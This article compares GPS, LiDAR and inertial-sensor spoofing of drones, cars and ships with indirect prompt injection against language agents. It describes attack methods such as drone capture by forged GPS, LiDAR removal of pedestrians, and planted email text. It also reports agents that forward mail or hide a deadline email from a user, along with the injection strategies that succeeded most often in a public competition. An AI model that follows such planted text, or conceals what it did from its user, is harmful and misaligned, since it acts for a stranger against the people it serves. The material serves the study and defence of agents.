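# Sensor spoofing of vehicles and drones as a model for indirect prompt injection in AI agents

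## What sensor spoofing and indirect prompt injection have in common

In sensor spoofing, an attacker feeds a machine's sensor a forged physical signal, such as a radio transmission that imitates a navigation satellite, and the sensor reports something false. Indirect prompt injection is an attack on language agents, which are large language models that work in a loop, calling software tools and reading the results. The attacker plants text in a web page, an email or other content that the agent will read, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user.

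In both sensor spoofing and indirect prompt injection, the attacker supplies part of what a machine observes without tampering with the machine itself. Spoofing does this with radio signals or light, and prompt injection does it with text. An observation here is anything a system takes in from outside before it acts, such as a position fix, a camera image, an email, or the output of a tool. Engineers of vehicles and aircraft had to deal with forged signals before language agents existed, and they have developed a range of defenses. The practical reason for comparing the two attacks is to find out whether any of those defenses would help a language agent.

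### The loop, and where the attacker writes into it

Vehicles and drones run through the same cycle as AI agents: they observe, orient, decide and act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described this cycle for fighter pilots, and roboticists later adopted it. Orienting means fitting new observations into a picture of the situation, and can count as part of deciding here. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) apply Boyd's loop to language agents and point out that the traditional analysis assumed trusted inputs.

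To hover over one spot, a drone uses a receiver that calculates its position from the signals of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo. The autopilot compares this position with the target position and adjusts the rotor speeds to correct any difference. The drone moves a little, the receiver calculates a new position, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose an attacker's transmitter shifts a drone's reported position fifty meters east. The autopilot detects an error and flies the drone west until the reported position matches the target, which leaves the drone fifty meters west of where it should be. More generally, if the reported position equals the true position plus an offset *b*, a controller that drives the reported position to the target drives the true position to the target minus *b*. Every component works correctly throughout, and a more precise autopilot carries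 out the attacker's displacement more precisely. Real drones also carry accelerometers and other sensors, which make the attack harder than this example suggests.

An agent that sorts email goes through the same cycle with text instead of coordinates. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The agent's context (all the text the model works from) initially holds only the developer's instructions, including descriptions of the available tools. The user's request goes in next, for example to file the invoices and flag anything urgent. The model processes the whole context and returns a decision, such as to call the tool that fetches unread messages. The tool runs, and its output goes into the context. The model then processes the enlarged context and decides again, until it returns a final answer.

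*ActGuard* (2026), a paper on auditing an agent's actions before they run, formalizes the same loop. At step *t*, the model picks an action *a* based on the user's request *q* and the history *H* of earlier actions and observations. Running the action yields an observation *o*, and the pair (*a*, *o*) is added to the history. The attacker can only replace an observation with a version that contains an added instruction, and can't change the request, the developer's instructions, the model, or the tools' code. For the email agent, anyone who can send the user a message can do this.

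The contaminated message stays in the agent's history and so enters every later context, as *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing agents with simulated attacks, states in its definition. Spoofing in navigation can have similarly lasting effects. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide warns pilots that the effects can set in late and can persist after the spoofing has ended. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for resilient navigation, excerpted the guide in *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026).

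### Jamming, hacking and jailbreaks

The FAA guide defines spoofing as the emission of GNSS-like signals that a receiver may acquire and track together with the intended signals or instead of them. This can give the receiver a false position, a false time or both. The FAA's glossary defines jamming as emissions that do not mimic satellite signals but interfere with the receiver's ability to acquire and track the real ones. A jammed receiver has no usable position, while a spoofed receiver has a wrong one and may show no sign of trouble. In a briefing, *GPS Interference*, Christina Clausnitzer of the FAA explained that receivers are vulnerable because the signals are faint and carry no authentication, and because most devices "blindly trust" whatever arrives.

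Language agents can also suffer a kind of jamming. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes attackers who suppress what an agent can retrieve or verify and so degrade its work on chosen tasks. The agent loses information, but its user may at least notice that answers are missing.

Neither spoofing nor indirect injection requires the attacker to break into the machine. Choi and colleagues assume in their threat model that the agent, its tools and the third-party services behind them are all benign and work as designed. An engineer who audited the software of a spoofed drone, or of an agent that had forwarded its user's mail to a stranger, would find the code unaltered. Ordinary measures against intrusion, such as patching and access control, therefore do not prevent these attacks.

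Jailbreaks also work through text, and the press often confuses them with prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two by who the attacker is in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types something intended to get around the restrictions on what the model may produce. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a resource that the model will take in, and the user is often the victim.

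A model faced with a jailbreak only needs to refuse, but an agent that refused to process any mailbox containing a suspicious message would fail its user and let anyone disable it by sending such a message. According to *PIPETTE*, the agent has to ignore the injected text and still keep the harmless data around it. The paper therefore scores every attacked run on whether the agent completed the attacker's task and whether it completed the user's. If it completed both, the user receives the expected result and has little reason to look further. The attack success rate, the usual measure in this field, is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached.

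### False reports and planted instructions

An attacker who controls part of what a system observes can give it false information about the world or plant an instruction. The system obeys the instruction even though the attacker has no authority over it.

A forged satellite position is a false report. A roadside sign whose text a robot treats as a command is a planted instruction, and UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes research on robots vulnerable to this. For a shopping agent, a wrong price on a page is a false report. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes a mild version in its tests, a checkout page whose total doesn't quite match the item prices. A sentence in an email telling the agent to forward the user's messages to an outside address is a planted instruction, and NIST gives a nearly identical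 example.

One way to tell a false observation from an injected order is to ask whether the system's action would have been right if the observation had been true. If the drone had really drifted fifty meters east, flying west would have been correct. If the displayed prices had been true, the agent would have been right to buy the item with the lowest one. The question doesn't apply to the forwarding sentence, because an order is neither true nor false. The problem is that the sentence's author has no right to direct the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as external content that steers an agent although its source has "no legitimate authority to direct the system".

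An attacker can't plant instructions in a conventional autopilot's position data, because a position fix is a set of numbers that the autopilot processes the same way whatever their values. Language models, as NIST notes, combine the channels for data and instructions, and both arrive as text. A second NIST publication, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, calls the resulting attack "agent hijacking" and treats it as the latest form of an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

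Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they sort the weaknesses of agents into six mechanisms. One is "instruction boundary collapse", in which a model misreads outside content as a command. Another is "untrusted observations", in which an adversary distorts the agent's picture of the world without issuing any command. They list sensors among the inputs at risk, along with web content and tool outputs. They consider instruction boundary collapse the primary mechanism of indirect prompt injection and say untrusted observations only amplify it.

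Choi and colleagues come closest, and they state the difference formally. Write *I* for the agent's instructions, *T* for data that the agent's own tools generate (the sender field of an email), *U* for data that an outsider can write (the body of the email) and *A* for the attacker's text, which always sits inside *U*. In what they call instruction injection, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text belonged to the instructions:

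LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In agent data injection it behaves almost as if the attacker's text belonged to the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The agent in the second equation still performs the user's task, but it uses the attacker's data. A report can also be false without being disguised as trusted data. A seller who posts a wrong price, for example, doesn't need a disguise, because the price appears where prices belong and the seller really wrote it. A forged satellite signal is closer to Choi and colleagues' case, because it misstates its own origin as well as the position. This difference matters for any defense that verifies who sent a message.

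In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) object to describing prompt injection as "instructions hidden in data". Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. A refund request isn't suspicious in itself, so the problem is whether the approval exists. A defense that cuts the agent off from everything in the email would stop the fraud, but it would also stop every genuine refund.

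One test used pairs of emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant was already authorized to act, and in the other it made no such claim. Two classifiers designed to detect injections had to tell the versions apart from the email alone. They scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was meant to show why this is hard. Neither version contains the override language that the classifiers learned to recognize, and a claim of authorization cannot be checked without knowing what the user authorized.

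The refund email is best seen as a mixed case, because its request depends on a false report that the department head approved the refund. The grammar of a sentence is therefore a poor guide to the kind of attack, and it is better to ask what a check would have to establish. Records can show whether the department head approved the refund, but no record can show whether "forward the mail" is true, because it is an instruction and makes no claim.

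### What a comparison should deliver

Raghavan and Schneier list prompt injection, sensor spoofing and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) as risks of the observing step. They argue that this step lacks authentication and integrity, and mention in passing that text, unlike a radar return, is not constrained by physics. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looks at power grids and other computer-controlled machinery. It calls deepfakes a "next-generation sensor spoofing threat" because generative models can now produce sensor readings and operators' voices that are physically consistent and get past standard anomaly detectors.

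*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the connection most directly. Embodied AI acts through a physical body, such as a robot or a self-driving car. The survey examines whether its failures stem from flaws in language models or from the older flaws of cyber-physical systems, in which software governs physical processes. It concludes that neither explanation suffices alone and that many failures arise from mismatches between the layers of perception, reasoning and control. According to the survey, research has tended to treat the robot either as a vulnerable brain, open to prompt injection and jailbreaks, or as a fragile body, open to attacks on sensors, actuators and timing.

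Four observations support this answer:

- A plan can make sense in words and still be physically unsafe, because language leaves out force, friction and timing.
- The same action can be harmless in one physical state and dangerous in another, so checking it once before execution is not enough.
- Small errors grow on the way from perception to action, partly because the layers rarely pass on how uncertain they are.
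- Steps that are safe one at a time can add up to something unsafe.

This argument is based on a reading of the literature and does not measure what share of failures each cause accounts for. The point about force and friction does not apply to an agent without a body, but the point about growing errors does. Xu and colleagues describe the same process in language agents, where an early mistake alters the context for each later decision. Ma and colleagues' contrast between physical systems and digital ones, in which identical inputs give identical outputs, is too sharp for language agents. NIST's work on agent hijacking found that repeating the same attack on the same agent can change the result, because a language model's output varies from one attempt to the next.

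The comparison helps someone protecting an agent mainly if it predicts which defenses will work. Every defense on a vehicle relies on some property of the observations, for example that a drone cannot jump a kilometer in a second, or that two sensors are unlikely to be wrong in the same way at once. A defense should carry over to an agent if the agent's observations have the same property, and should fail otherwise, even if it has worked well on aircraft.

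The distinction between reports and instructions already leads to predictions of this sort. Comparing sources can expose a false price, because another page may show the right one, but it can't expose an order to forward mail, because the order contains no factual claim that a second source could contradict. A barrier between instructions and data should stop the order but let the false price through. In a similar test by Choi and colleagues, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts against state-of-the-art agent defenses, while data injection succeeded in up to 50%.

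## How false signals mislead vehicles and drones

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as the delay of a radio signal or the brightness of light, into numbers, and the vehicle's software works only with those numbers. When an attacker falsifies them, the effect depends on the sensor. A false position reading sends a drone to the wrong place, while a false rotation reading can tip it over.

### Satellite navigation

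A GNSS receiver calculates its position from travel times. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. The receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance, which for satellite *i* is

*r*ᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *c*δ

Here *x* is the receiver's position, *s*ᵢ is the position of satellite *i*, *c* is the speed of light and δ is the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

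These equations don't depend on who sent the signals. If a transmitter imitates several satellites at once and delays each imitation to match the same false location, the equations have a consistent solution at that location. A delay of one microsecond adds about 300 meters to the measured distance to a satellite.

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) explain in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* that a receiver accepts a fake GPS signal because it locks on to the stronger signal. The format of civil GPS signals is public, and for decades they carried nothing that proved their origin. Military GPS is encrypted and much harder to forge. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) reported in *Drone Hack* that proposals to add authentication to civil GPS were still years from implementation.

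On June 19, 2012, Shepard and colleagues at the University of Texas used their spoofer to capture a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the US Department of Homeland Security had invited them to test the device. The drone was a Hornet Mini, a small helicopter of a type that police forces used. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* gives its price as $80,000. The drone hovered about 18 meters above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop some 620 meters away.

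The forged signals closely matched the real ones at first, so the receiver switched to them without a visible jump. The spoofer then introduced a false velocity and a matching change in position. The autopilot flew the drone in the opposite direction to compensate. In the last three captures, the receiver's readings showed the drone rising, and the autopilot forced it down. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control.

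The forged GPS signal forced the Hornet Mini to descend even though the drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported. Its navigation software used a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's next position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter used vertical velocity from GPS to make the prediction, so the forged signal caused an error in the estimated height. Corrections from the altimeter, which was not spoofed, did not fully cancel that error.

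Across the tests at White Sands and at the university, the team briefly controlled drones in all three dimensions. They found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer one, because once the spoofer has broken the autopilot's feedback loop, the spoofer's operator has to know the drone's true position to within meters, in real time, and predict how the autopilot will respond. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, later worked out the conditions for capturing a drone and the range of control an attacker has afterwards.

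The test conditions favored the attacker. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". Shepard and colleagues used the drone in its "stock" configuration. The test showed that an attacker can capture a drone that relies on civil GPS, but it did not cover drones that can detect spoofing and switch to flying without GPS. Shepard and colleagues expected that combination to make an attack much harder.

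An attacker can sometimes succeed by shifting a drone's GPS position only slightly. Ordinary GPS error is several meters, so most defenses for single drones ignore shifts of up to about ten meters, according to Yao and colleagues. A lone drone can usually tolerate such a shift, but in a swarm, each drone steers partly by the positions its neighbors report, so one drone's error affects the others.

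Yao and colleagues simulated a swarm of five drones flying around an obstacle. Spoofing one drone moved it away from a neighbor, and the neighbor's software closed the gap to keep the formation. The software gave this correction more weight than avoiding the obstacle, and the neighbor flew into the obstacle. The spoofed drone never collided with anything, so an investigator would have trouble identifying it as the cause. The team's better search tool found harmful cases of this kind at an average rate of 60.2% for one swarm control algorithm and 86.5% for another. These results come only from simulation and assume an attacker who knows the route, the obstacle's position and the control algorithm.

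Cars also use satellite positioning. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes a spoofing attack on a car's navigation system that makes the car leave its planned route. Self-driving cars usually combine GPS with other sensors to locate themselves, and researchers have also attacked this combination.

### LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance with laser light. The sensor emits a pulse, times the reflection and multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light. It repeats this in many directions to produce a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of measured points. Software then searches the point cloud for cars and pedestrians.

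A simple LiDAR treats any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as its own echo, so an attacker with a laser can make it detect false objects or miss real ones. The 2021 survey describes an early experiment in which replayed laser signals produced two ghost walls. A replayed pulse arrives later than the original, so it can't make an object appear closer than the attacker. Later attacks got around this limit by predicting where the sensor would scan next. Many recent sensors randomly vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the prediction.

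Removal attacks don't need such precise timing. They flood the sensor with pulses that overwrite the true echoes, so the points representing a pedestrian disappear or scatter. Some newer sensors encode a pattern in the interval between two pulses and reject echoes that don't match it. Manufacturers introduced this "pulse fingerprinting" to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but it also makes removal harder.

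Until recently, experimenters had tried LiDAR spoofing only at short range, on targets that stood still or moved at walking pace. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested it at longer range and on a faster car in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They placed a spoofing device beside a private test road and aimed it automatically at a car approaching from up to 110 meters away. A pedestrian stood two meters from the lane. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h while its roof-mounted LiDAR recorded the scene, and the team measured how often detection software failed to find the pedestrian.

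The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two recent sensors, each with its own detection software. The rates without an attack are calculated from the detection rates that Sato and colleagues published for normal driving.

| Distance to pedestrian | First sensor, missed under attack | First sensor, missed without attack | Fingerprinting sensor, missed under attack | Fingerprinting sensor, missed without attack |
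|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |

With the first sensor, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of measurements until the car was 20 meters away. That is the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. The attack still worked when the car drove faster.

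A version of the attack adapted to the fingerprinting sensor always succeeded beyond 40 meters. Between 20 and 30 meters, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. This poor baseline makes it difficult to say how much the fingerprinting helped. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's weaker result at close range mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the sensor's pulses.

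The team also tested a vehicle that drove itself, which none of these runs involved. It was a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, with an older LiDAR whose scan pattern was predictable. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven meters short of an inflatable mock car. Under a removal attack, it drove into the mock car at about 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, a ghost wall stopped the vehicle for as long as the attack lasted.

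The study showed separately that spoofing can hide a pedestrian from a fast-moving sensor and that it can make a slow self-driving vehicle crash. A high-speed crash is a plausible inference from these results, but the experiments used a straight, flat road and a known sensor height, and Autoware detected objects by LiDAR alone. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures, and they notified several companies before publishing.

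### Cameras and inertial sensors

A camera measures how much light reaches each point of its image chip. Software has to infer the rest, including distance, because a single image doesn't directly measure depth. A bright light aimed at the lens can blind the camera, which is comparable to jamming. With a printed or projected picture, the camera records the light correctly, but the software mistakes a flat image for a solid object or misreads a sign. The car may then brake for nothing or fail to stop when a sign requires it.

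In this second kind of attack, the sensor reading is accurate but the software misinterprets it. The software learned to recognize objects by their appearance, so the attacker reproduces that appearance. Bystanders may not notice an attack that uses infrared light, which many cameras register but people can't see. Sato and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used infrared laser reflections to attack traffic sign recognition. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, cites newer attacks on depth estimation and on the maps that cars build as they drive. It also cites one that draws a camera-guided tracking system closer to whatever it is following.

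Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's own motion. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. In the cheap chips that small drones carry, a microscopic mass hangs on springs, and the chip measures how far the mass moves. The mass has a resonant frequency, at which small repeated pushes build up into a large swing. Sound at that frequency can shake the mass while the drone is still, causing the chip to report false motion.

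Sound attacks work because the sensor chip also responds to sound, which its designers didn't mean it to measure, whereas GPS and LiDAR spoofing imitate a legitimate signal. Authenticating signals doesn't help against sound attacks, because a gyroscope's readings don't come from a sender. Physical shielding can help, and sound weakens quickly with distance.

False gyroscope readings affect a drone more immediately than false GPS positions do. The flight controller reads the gyroscope many times a second to keep the drone level, so if a reading shows a rotation that isn't happening, the controller rotates the drone in the opposite direction. This can make the drone unstable, whereas a false GPS position moves it but leaves it otherwise flying normally. Yao and colleagues list accelerometers, gyroscopes and GPS among the channels through which false measurements can crash a drone.

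### Interference with aircraft, ships and road vehicles

Outside research, most of the evidence concerns satellite navigation. After Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone in December 2011, an Iranian engineer said that false coordinates had made it land. This is one of the best-known spoofing claims, but also one of the weakest. Shepard and colleagues considered it "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals.

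The *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, draws on data recorded automatically by the aircraft of participating airlines. GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures are a poor measure of spoofing because a well-spoofed receiver still has a signal and may not record a loss. IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

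According to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026), reports of jamming in IATA's incident database were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher. Part of the increase could reflect crews' growing readiness to recognize and report interference.

A spoofed position can shift the cockpit map display and trigger a false "pull up" terrain warning or suppress a genuine one. The aircraft may also broadcast its false position to air traffic control. IATA found that receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, writes for the European aviation safety agency EASA that the aircraft stays fully controllable, but the crew's workload and uncertainty rise. In July 2026, EASA added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to its safety bulletin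 on the problem.

Jamming also remains common. Two waves of it hit northern Europe in November 2026 (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*). Interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland, and the plane had to climb again. It landed on time using a different approach.

Ships broadcast their GPS positions by radio to avoid collisions, and these broadcasts can reveal GPS spoofing. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, examined the broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They looked for physically impossible movements, such as ships crossing land, that affected many vessels in the same area at once, because a faulty transmitter or falsified broadcast would affect only one ship. They found 31 persistent hotspots, with strong evidence of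 spoofing in at least 22 of them.

One hotspot was in the Red Sea off Sudan. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground there in May 2025, four months after the period with the clearest signs of spoofing in the area. According to Georgia Tech (2026), the ship's displayed position had moved far from its true one. The accident, which was attributed to spoofing, cost millions of dollars and left the ship stuck for more than five weeks. Unlike the White Sands test, it involved a vessel with a crew on board.

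The war with Iran brought interference on a larger scale in 2026. In a March 10 advisory, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) counted more than 600 disruptions of satellite navigation in 24 hours in and around the Strait of Hormuz, affecting several hundred ships and other maritime assets. The count combines jamming and spoofing. At the end of May, JMIC still described the interference near the strait as "consistent".

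Spoofing of road vehicles is much less well documented. Every physical LiDAR attack in Sato and colleagues' overview of earlier work was a research experiment. This doesn't rule out deliberate spoofing of road vehicles outside research, particularly through GPS. Such a case would be harder to find than one at sea, because cars don't publicly broadcast their positions as ships and airliners do.

### Why small drones are more exposed

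Airliners that lose satellite navigation can still find their way. IATA's list of fallbacks includes ground-based radio beacons, inertial navigation, visual references and directions from air traffic controllers. A self-driving car has cameras, often has LiDAR and radar, and can use its wheels' rotation to measure how far it has traveled. If its sensors disagree, it can slow down or stop.

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones navigate by GPS alone. They rely on it to follow a route, stay out of forbidden areas and return home. Drones also commonly return home when they lose the radio link with their operator, so this emergency procedure depends on the same vulnerable signal. Even to hover in place, a drone needs to know its position, because otherwise it drifts with the wind.

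Cheap inertial sensors can track a drone's position for only a short time without an outside signal such as GPS. The software adds up the accelerometer's readings over time to get speed, then adds up speed to get distance. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration therefore becomes a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.02 m/s², the drone's estimate is off by 36 meters after one minute and by 3.6 kilometers after ten.

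Small drones often can't carry better equipment because of limits on size, weight and power, as Sharifi and colleagues point out. For example, an antenna array that can suppress signals from a jammer's direction is too large for a small multirotor, and a heavier sensor or more powerful processor shortens the flight. Yao and colleagues note that GPS jamming brought down 46 drones during a show in Hong Kong.

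Drones also lack a crew. JMIC advised ships near Hormuz to compare their GPS position with radar ranges and visual bearings on landmarks. A drone flying beyond its operator's sight has nobody on board to make that comparison.

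## How planted text takes over a language agent

Planted text can contain instructions for a language agent to follow, whereas a drone's software still determines how to respond to a forged position. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form that expects data, such as a surname. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023).

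### From planted text to tool call

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 uses the familiar example of an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward internal messages to an outside address. The user later asks the agent to summarize the inbox.

The attacker only has to place the text, which rarely takes any skill because many of the places agents read are open to strangers by design. Anyone can send an email, review a product or comment on a public software project. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

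The user's request sets off the rest. Once the agent has fetched the messages, they join the rest of its context, which the model receives as one long sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The model then produces its output one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it:

P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *x*) = ∏ₜ P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

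Here *x* is the whole context, with the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched emails joined end to end, and the *y*s are the output tokens. The formula has no term for who wrote each part of *x*. If the hidden text makes a forwarding command the most probable continuation, the model produces one.

A tool call is only text in an agreed format. The surrounding software recognizes the format, checks that the tool exists and runs it with the user's permissions. If planted text has led the agent to call a mail-forwarding tool, the mail server receives a valid request from an account allowed to forward mail. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

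### Why nothing enforces who may command

Ordinary programs can keep commands and data apart. The standard remedy for SQL injection is to send the database a fixed command and, separately, the values to fill in, so that the database never treats a value as a command. Language agents have no separate channel for data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property "privilege isolation".

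Developers use special markers to show where the user's message begins and where a tool's output ends. Careful software can keep outsiders from inserting the real markers, but an imitation in ordinary characters may still work. The model learned what the markers mean from examples, and no separate mechanism checks that it follows them.

Developers also train models to prioritize the developer's and user's instructions over anything in a tool's output. This makes models less likely to follow planted text, and the figures below show that it can help a great deal. But refusal is still a learned tendency that depends on how the text is phrased and what surrounds it. A computer's processor, by contrast, blocks a privileged operation from an unprivileged program every time.

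Whether a model follows planted text can depend heavily on where the text appears, as with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model does as well as its predecessor or better on every reported prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the weakness to text that users paste into the conversation. A pasted document is part of the user's own message, which the model has most reason to obey, even if a stranger wrote the document.

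A rule against obeying anything in a tool's output would break many legitimate tasks. A programmer may ask an agent to set up a project by following its configuration files, or to check a page and act on what it finds. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and point out that most tests of agent security leave them out. An agent that ignored all outside instructions would do well on those tests but fail at the programmer's request. The agent has to work out which instructions the user meant it to follow, and it can judge only from its context, which includes the attacker's text.

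### A public competition

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents for a share of $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

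Each scenario began partway through a conversation in which the agent was doing a harmless task. The participant could fill in one designated spot in the content the agent was about to read, such as the body of an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. The agent then took one turn, in which it could call several tools. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. The published success rates cover only 37 scenarios because the other four were used only in a preliminary round.

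To count as successful, an attack had to make the agent perform a specific harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, the user asks whether any urgent emails have come in. A passage planted in a marketing email gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

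Dziemian and colleagues added this concealment requirement because users tend to read only the final answer. Most agents keep a log of their tool calls, but few people would search a long log for one wrong step.

A program checked whether the agent carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final answer concealed it. An attack counted as successful only if it passed both checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of the attempts that led to the harmful action also passed the concealment check. An attacker who didn't mind being discovered would therefore have succeeded at about twice the published rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about four times the published rate against Opus 4.5.

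Success rates also varied by the kind of task. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1% on screen-operating agents and 2.5% on coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which Dziemian and colleagues suspect were closer to the models' safety training.

Across all the models, general ability correlated only weakly with vulnerability to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

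Of the common strategies, planting text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of the attempts that used it. One template, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Both exploit the missing boundary by passing off an attacker's text as text from inside the system.

#### An upper bound, with exceptions

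Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of successful attacks in real life. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which action they had to cause, and could watch the agent's response and try again. A real attacker usually has to guess what the user asked and which tools the agent has. The organizers also had developers switch off the filters that many commercial products place around the model.

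The term "upper bound" fits these conditions but is too strong for the measured rates, which average over all participants, including beginners. A skilled attacker does better than the average. A separate Gray Swan test used only attacks that the company considered very strong. A single such attack got through to Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, about nine times the model's rate in the competition, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The competition also excluded attacks that unfold over several turns, in which the attacker could build on the agent's earlier responses.

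The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because most models faced a similar number of attackers and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Hiding the models' identities mattered because several AI companies sponsored the event, and Anthropic, whose models came out best, had proposed it and advised on its design. However, most models ran with reasoning mode off, which may have put some at a disadvantage. Kimi K2 resisted attacks better with it on.

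### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in the competition. The most detailed figures from autumn 2026 are in Anthropic's September report on Fable 5.1, now succeeded by Fable 5.2. Gray Swan tested the models with 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. In another test, an automated attacker called Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade on those scenarios against earlier Claude models.

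The table shows how often the attacks succeeded without Anthropic's dedicated defenses against prompt injection. The first three columns give the chance that at least one of the stated number of attempts succeeds, using attacks that Gray Swan collected.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Shade, share of attempts | Shade, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
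| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

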